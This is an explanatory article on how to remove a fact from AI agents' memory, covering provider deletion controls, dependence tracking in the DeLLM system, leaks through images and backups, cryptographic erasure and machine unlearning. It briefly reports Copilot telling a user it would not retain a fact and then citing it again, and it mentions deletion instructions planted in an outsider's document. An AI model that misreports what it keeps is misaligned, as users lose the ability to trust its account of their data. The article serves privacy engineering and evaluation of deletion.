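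To remove one fact from ChatGPT, a user may have to delete it from the memory summary and saved memories, delete every chat that mentions it (including archived chats, since archiving deletes nothing), delete files from the Library, and disconnect any app that contains it. Deleting a chat also removes any data from connected apps held in it, according to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*. The 30-day limit for deleting chats doesn't apply to those that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the account, or that it must keep for security or legal reasons, such as a legal hold.

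Google's timetable is longer and more detailed. Google aims to remove deleted data from view immediately, after which it may no longer use the data for personalisation. Full deletion from its storage systems generally takes around two months, often including a recovery period of up to a month for accidental deletions. Encrypted backups can keep the data for up to six months. Google also warns that deleting an email in Gmail may not affect Gemini until days later.

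When Claude kept its memory in a daily summary, information from a deleted chat dropped out at the next update. Claude now saves memories as separate topics, which Anthropic says remain after the original chat expires or the user deletes it, so the user has to delete them separately. If the user turns off the setting for sensitive topics, Claude deletes the sensitive items it has already saved.

An employer's deletion schedule may not cover the agent's memory. An organisation can set Microsoft's software to delete Copilot chats after three months, but Microsoft says this rule doesn't apply to Copilot's memories. An administrator would have to search for those memories and delete them separately.

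Following all these steps removes the copies that a provider offers a control for deleting. ChatGPT and Replika have both recalled facts after apparently full deletion, which suggests that other copies may remain.

### Why a fact survives in later replies

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives several examples of commercial agents failing to delete information completely. In one, a user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, and ChatGPT brought it up in its next reply. In another, the user removed a fact from Copilot's saved memories. Copilot replied that it would not retain the fact, but then referred to it again because it was still in the chat history.

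Gemini lets users delete individual prompts, but a deleted prompt's information can remain in later replies. Ohrimenko tested an eight-message conversation in which the user and the model alternated, starting with the user. The user says in message 1 that they live in Paris, and the model confirms it in message 2. Messages 4 and 8 don't name the city, but a reader can infer it from them, as they could from a list of walks along the Seine. Someone who searches for "Paris" and deletes messages 1 and 2 will miss messages 4 and 8.

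To find all the affected messages, the system has to record what it gave the model each time. The context of a reply is the set of messages in the prompt that produced it. In Ohrimenko's example, message 1 was in the context of replies 2, 4 and 8, while reply 6 depended only on the question before it. An arrow from one message to another means that the first was in the context of the second:

```
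1 ──┬──> 2
    ├──> 4 <── 3
    └──> 8 <── 7

5 ─────> 6
```

The dependence set of a message *m* contains *m* itself, every reply that had *m* in its context, every reply that had one of those replies in its context, and so on:

$$\mathrm{Dep}(m) = \{m\} \cup \bigcup_{m' \in \mathrm{context}^{-1}(m)} \mathrm{Dep}(m')$$

Here $\mathrm{context}^{-1}(m)$ is the set of replies that had *m* in their context. Software can find the dependence set by starting at *m* and following the arrows until there are none left. From message 1, they lead to 2, 4 and 8, so

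$$\mathrm{Dep}(1) = \{1, 2, 4, 8\}$$

Deletion, by Ohrimenko's definition, removes these four messages and leaves 3, 5, 6 and 7.

The chain of arrows matters because a fact can remain in the prompt, as well as in storage, after the message it came from is gone. In a variant of the example, the model received only the last five messages, so its prompt for reply 8 contained messages 3 to 7 but not message 1. It still revealed the location because the prompt included reply 4, which had been written from message 1.

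Under the strict definition, it is also hard to delete a memory from an ordinary agent. If the system always includes the previous exchange in the prompt, each reply depends on the one before it, so deleting one message means deleting every later reply. Similarly, if the system writes a profile summary from all past chats and loads that summary into every new one, nearly everything the agent writes afterwards depends on nearly everything the principal said before. Removing the knee operation could then mean deleting years of unrelated conversations.

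### How well tracked deletion works

Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, keeps the dependence sets small by giving the model less to read. It stores every message in a database and, for each new question, retrieves up to five earlier messages that are similar enough in meaning. It then records a link from each of these to the reply, which takes little space because it stores only a few message numbers per reply. When the user asks to delete something, DeLLM searches for matching messages, follows the links from them, and removes everything it reaches.

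In one experiment, each of 100 invented people told the agent ten facts, made five requests that drew on them, and then asked it to remove one. In another, the user asked to delete 40 facts about two invented authors, while 400 facts about 20 others were to stay. The table gives the share of questions about the deleted facts that each system answered correctly before and after the request. A language model judged the answers.

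| Model | System | Personal facts, before | Personal facts, after | Author facts, before | Author facts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | No memory | 1% | 1% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Ordinary memory | 100% | 96% | 75% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | DeLLM | 100% | 2.5% | 95% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | No memory | 1.7% | 1.7% | 35% | 35% |
| GPT-5-nano | Ordinary memory | 100% | 98.5% | 89% | 95% |
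| GPT-5-nano | DeLLM | 100% | 2.5% | 92.5% | 37.5% |

After the deletion request, the agents with ordinary memory still correctly answered 96% to 98.5% of the questions about deleted personal facts, compared with 2.5% for DeLLM. DeLLM correctly answered a larger share of the questions about the author facts, but a model that had never received those facts scored about the same, so most of DeLLM's correct answers there were probably guesses.

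The comparison is uneven because the ordinary agents couldn't delete anything. They had instructions to remove information on request, but the whole conversation stayed in the prompt. The result shows that asking a model to forget has almost no effect, but it doesn't measure how well a commercial delete button works.

GPT-5-nano's accuracy on the author questions rose from 89% to 95% after the user asked it to forget the answers. Ohrimenko suggests this is probably because each request repeated the fact, which put it closer to the question in the prompt. A user who types "forget that I had a knee operation" also tells the agent about the operation again. DeLLM avoids this by not storing deletion requests.

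A simpler method is to delete every message that resembles the request closely enough, without tracking what was derived from what. Ohrimenko tried this on 20 of the invented people with GPT-4.1-nano. With a fairly loose similarity threshold, the agent still answered 9% of the questions about deleted facts, and its accuracy on facts it was supposed to keep fell from 100% to 86%. Matching DeLLM's deletion rate required an even looser threshold, which cut accuracy on the facts to be kept to 25.8%, compared with 100% for DeLLM. The right threshold also varied with the material, so a developer can't tune it once and rely on it. A strict threshold left about 80% of the deleted facts answerable in these conversations but only 40% in another set.

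### What tracking misses

These tests used two small models and short conversations. DeLLM's small contexts made it somewhat less accurate on questions about 100 ordinary conversations of five sessions each. It scored 79% with GPT-4.1-nano and 69% with GPT-5-nano, compared with 84% and 76% for agents that received the whole conversation. DeLLM did better than those agents on the longer author facts, probably because its contexts contained less irrelevant text.

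DeLLM also doesn't track links between the user's own messages, since the agent didn't produce them. If someone writes "I live in Paris" and also mentions that they usually run next to the Seine, a search for the first message may not find the second. Loosening the search would catch more of these messages but also delete more unrelated ones.

*MemCut* (2026) studied facts that someone can piece together from evidence left after a deletion. Facts that depend on a chain of relations were usually the hardest to remove, with the highest rate of recovery after cleanup in 12 of 16 combinations of memory system and settings. For example, one note might name the principal's physiotherapist and another might record that this physiotherapist treats only people recovering from surgery. Together they imply that the principal had surgery, though neither mentions a knee or an operation. The evidence in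 such chains names the right people and firms but shares few words with the deletion request, so a similarity search tends to miss it.

Images can also reveal a deleted fact. In an example from *MemLeak* (2026), a user had stored a preference for diving in warm tropical water. The system deleted the text and every photo tagged with that preference, but other photos and notes can still reveal such a preference. *MemLeak* tested the memory package Mem0 and recovered 16.3% of deleted facts from what remained. Of the leaks through images, 47% could not be found in the text, so a text-only audit would miss them.

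Tracking dependence can also lead to deleting too much. A reply counts as dependent if the message was in its prompt, even if the message made no difference to it. A recipe the agent wrote while the message about the knee operation was in its prompt would be deleted too. Ohrimenko suggests milder versions, such as removing only the replies that had the message directly in their context, or estimating which messages influenced each reply. For a personal agent, the full set of dependent replies is probably more useful as a list for the principal to review than as a list to delete automatically.

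### A procedure for deleting one fact

If the principal confirms that they want all record of the knee operation deleted from everything the provider controls, the software first has to check whether a legal hold covers any of it. If not, it should immediately block the matching entries from use while it looks for the rest. Google similarly stops using data for personalisation before it starts clearing it from storage.

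A word search for "knee" finds the obvious messages. A search by meaning adds messages about surgery or crutches, and it can include doubtful matches because the principal will check the results. The software should also look up people and places linked to the matches, such as the physiotherapist, and search captions and images.

**Listing the derived copies.** From each match, the software follows the provenance records to everything made from it. The list for the knee might look like this:

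| Copy | How the software finds it | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat message about the operation | Search | Delete |
| Reply with exercises for after surgery | Provenance | Delete |
| "Needs a ground-floor room until March" | Provenance | Ask the principal |
| Sentence in the profile summary | Provenance | Rebuild the summary |
| Search index entries for all of these | Link to each item | Delete |
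| Email asking the hotel for a room | Action log | Name the recipient; the agent can't take it back |
| Physiotherapy appointment in the calendar | Search of connected accounts | Ask the principal |

The log entry for the email can stay if it records only that the agent wrote to the hotel on the principal's instruction. If it mentions the knee, the software should remove those words and keep the rest.

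*MEMOREPAIR* (2026), which describes a system for repairing agents' memory, points out that cached results and skills learned from a source can stay visible after the source is gone. For example, if the agent saved a routine for booking hotels while the principal was on crutches, the routine may still filter out every hotel without a lift after the memory of the crutches is deleted.

**Confirming with the user.** Ohrimenko proposes that the system show the user every message it intends to remove, with the reason for each, and ask for confirmation before deleting them. This also protects against deletion instructions in an outsider's document. The list should appear on a settings page, because a confirmation in the chat would become another record of the deletion.

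DeLLM deletes a whole message if any part of it matches, so a principal who mentioned the knee in a long message about a work deadline would lose the deadline too. Splitting messages into sentences avoids this, but a sentence such as "it still hurts on stairs" then loses its link to the sentence before it. A reasonable compromise is to delete only the sentences that the principal selects.

After deleting a memory, the system should write a new version of any summary that used it, working only from the sources that remain. For example, if the deleted memory was about the user's knee and the system asks the model to remove the knee from the old summary, the model may keep "prefers hotels with step-free access", which came from that memory. If one summary draws on another, the system should rebuild the other one first. In *MEMOREPAIR*, a repaired item may have to wait until other repaired items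 are available.

Rebuilding requires the sources, so it conflicts with short retention periods. If the agent deletes its transcripts after a month, it can't use them to rewrite a two-year-old summary without the deleted memory. Building the summary from saved facts, each with its own source and expiry date, mostly avoids this problem. If neither the transcripts nor the facts remain, the safest choice is to delete the affected passage.

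**Clearing indexes and old rows.** Databases often mark a row as deleted without overwriting it. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) lists where the text can remain, including free database pages and index files that still hold vectors marked as deleted. Mem0 version 2.2.1 also writes the old text of a deleted memory to its history table, according to the paper's analysis of the code. In the paper's test, 2,795 conversation turns produced 967 derived memories, so a provider can't leave this cleanup to users.

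A deletion is incomplete if it removes a memory from the database but not from the search index, and the software has to be able to detect this. When a customer deletes a project in Google Cloud, Google sends a signal to the relevant products, waits for each to acknowledge it, and sends it again if necessary. An agent's note store, search index and cache could acknowledge deletions in the same way.

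**Letting backups expire.** Removing one entry from a backup is often impractical, so providers usually wait until the whole backup expires. During that time, nobody should use it except to recover from a failure. Restoring it brings back deleted memories, such as a record of the user's knee operation, so the software has to repeat every deletion made since the backup.

Cryptographic erasure, which *Forget the Lineage* applies to agents' memory, is faster. The system encrypts records with keys that it stores elsewhere. Destroying a record's key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including the ones in backups. The system must also destroy the keys to derived memories, or a summary encrypted with a different key will still contain the fact. It must not store the keys in the backups they protect.

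*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) describes a test developers can use to check that a deletion worked. The test plants a secret in the memory, deletes it, and then tries to extract it from the raw records and the summaries separately. It reports the worse of the two scores, which is the right choice because an average would hide a summary that still contained the whole secret.

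### Stopping the agent from learning it again

A deleted fact can return even when the deletion worked. If the principal deletes a saved fact but keeps the chat it came from, the agent may extract the fact again the next time it updates the profile summary.

The obvious remedy, a list of things not to relearn, can itself record the deleted facts, as in an entry that reads "don't save anything about the principal's knee operation." Such an entry may also be the easiest record of the operation for a thief to find, because the list collects exactly the facts the principal most wanted to hide. If the model has to read the list to obey it, the fact is also back in the prompt.

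Replacing the words with a fingerprint, a string of characters computed from the text, is only a partial fix. An ordinary fingerprint matches only the exact wording, so an entry for "knee operation" won't stop the agent from saving "meniscus surgery". Someone who steals the list could also compute fingerprints for a few thousand common medical conditions and look for matches. Including a secret key in the calculation stops a thief who doesn't have the key, but it doesn't stop the provider. An embedding would match other wordings, but only because it represents the meaning the principal wanted removed.

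The list's contents depend on where the deleted fact could come back from. To stop the system from extracting the fact again from old messages, the list needs only their identifiers, as in "message 4,127: do not extract". Once a message is gone, its identifier reveals nothing by itself. If the longest-lived backup expires after six months, the software can delete the identifier then, because nothing could bring the message back. If the principal keeps the original chat, the identifier has to stay on the list for as long as the chat exists.

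Identifiers can't prevent the agent from saving a new mention. If the principal brings up the knee again next year, only a rule that describes the subject could stop the agent from saving it. A broad rule such as "save nothing about health" reveals much less than a specific one, but it also blocks useful facts such as a nut allergy. Without a rule, the agent would treat the new mention like any other health fact and ask before saving it. That seems the better default, since someone who mentions the knee again may want help with it.

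### Proof that leaves no copy

A principal may want proof of deletion, and a provider may need it when someone complains. The proof should give the date, the number of items deleted, the systems that acknowledged the deletion, and the date when the last backup expires. It should not describe the content, because a certificate that reads "we deleted your note about a knee operation on 5 December" still keeps a record of the operation. The provider can store the proof under a random reference number and give the principal the same number. If the principal wants to remember what the number refers to, they can write that down themselves.

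Even a record without content shows that something happened. In the Paris example, the message numbers jump from 3 to 5 after deletion, and two questions have lost their answers. Questions 3 and 7 might hint at the missing subject. Google gives the example of someone who deletes an address they searched for in Google Maps. Their account may still store that they have used the directions feature. That record is harmless, but an entry such as "used the separation checklist" would not be. Deletion records should therefore have their own retention period, which could end when the last backup expires, or somewhat later if the provider needs time to answer complaints.

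A workplace may currently have no such record. Microsoft says its workplace Copilot does not record memory actions in the organisation's audit log.

A certificate shows that the software ran, not that nothing remains. The strictest test is whether the memory after deletion matches one that never contained the fact. Ramesh (2026) tried this test with Gemma 3, an open model from Google, in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*. The memory consisted of rows of numbers inside the running model instead of text, and the system kept a record of which rows belonged to each exchange. To delete an exchange, the system excluded its rows and used the remaining ones to recalculate the part that chose what to read.

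Afterwards the model disclosed fewer of the deleted answers than when it was only told to forget. But an attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never stored the exchange, because the exchange may already have influenced the remaining rows, as happens with replies 4 and 8 in the Paris conversation. The method is also at an early stage. In the 4-billion-parameter version, it passed the checks on six of eight records, and fewer records qualified in the smaller and larger versions.

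### If the chats have trained a model

Everything so far concerns text or numbers that the system stores separately from the model's weights. DeLLM can delete the Paris messages because the conversation never changed the weights. If the provider has trained a model on the chat, deleting the chat doesn't undo the training.

Removing the influence of training data is called machine unlearning. The exact method is to retrain the model, or the affected part of it, without the data. This takes a lot of computation for a large model and is not feasible for every request. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights to cancel the estimated effect of the data. They take less computation, but Ohrimenko notes that researchers have sometimes extracted the supposedly removed data from the adjusted model.

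A single remark about a knee may leave no recoverable trace in the weights, but neither the principal nor the provider can easily confirm that. Keeping such remarks out of training is much simpler. The principal can turn off training before discussing anything they might later want to erase, and the provider can wait a few weeks before adding new chats to a training set, so that chats deleted early are left out. The deletion procedure should also cover training sets that the provider hasn't used yet. If de-identified chats are no longer linked to an account, the provider can't find and delete one person's messages, so it should warn users of this before they share anything.
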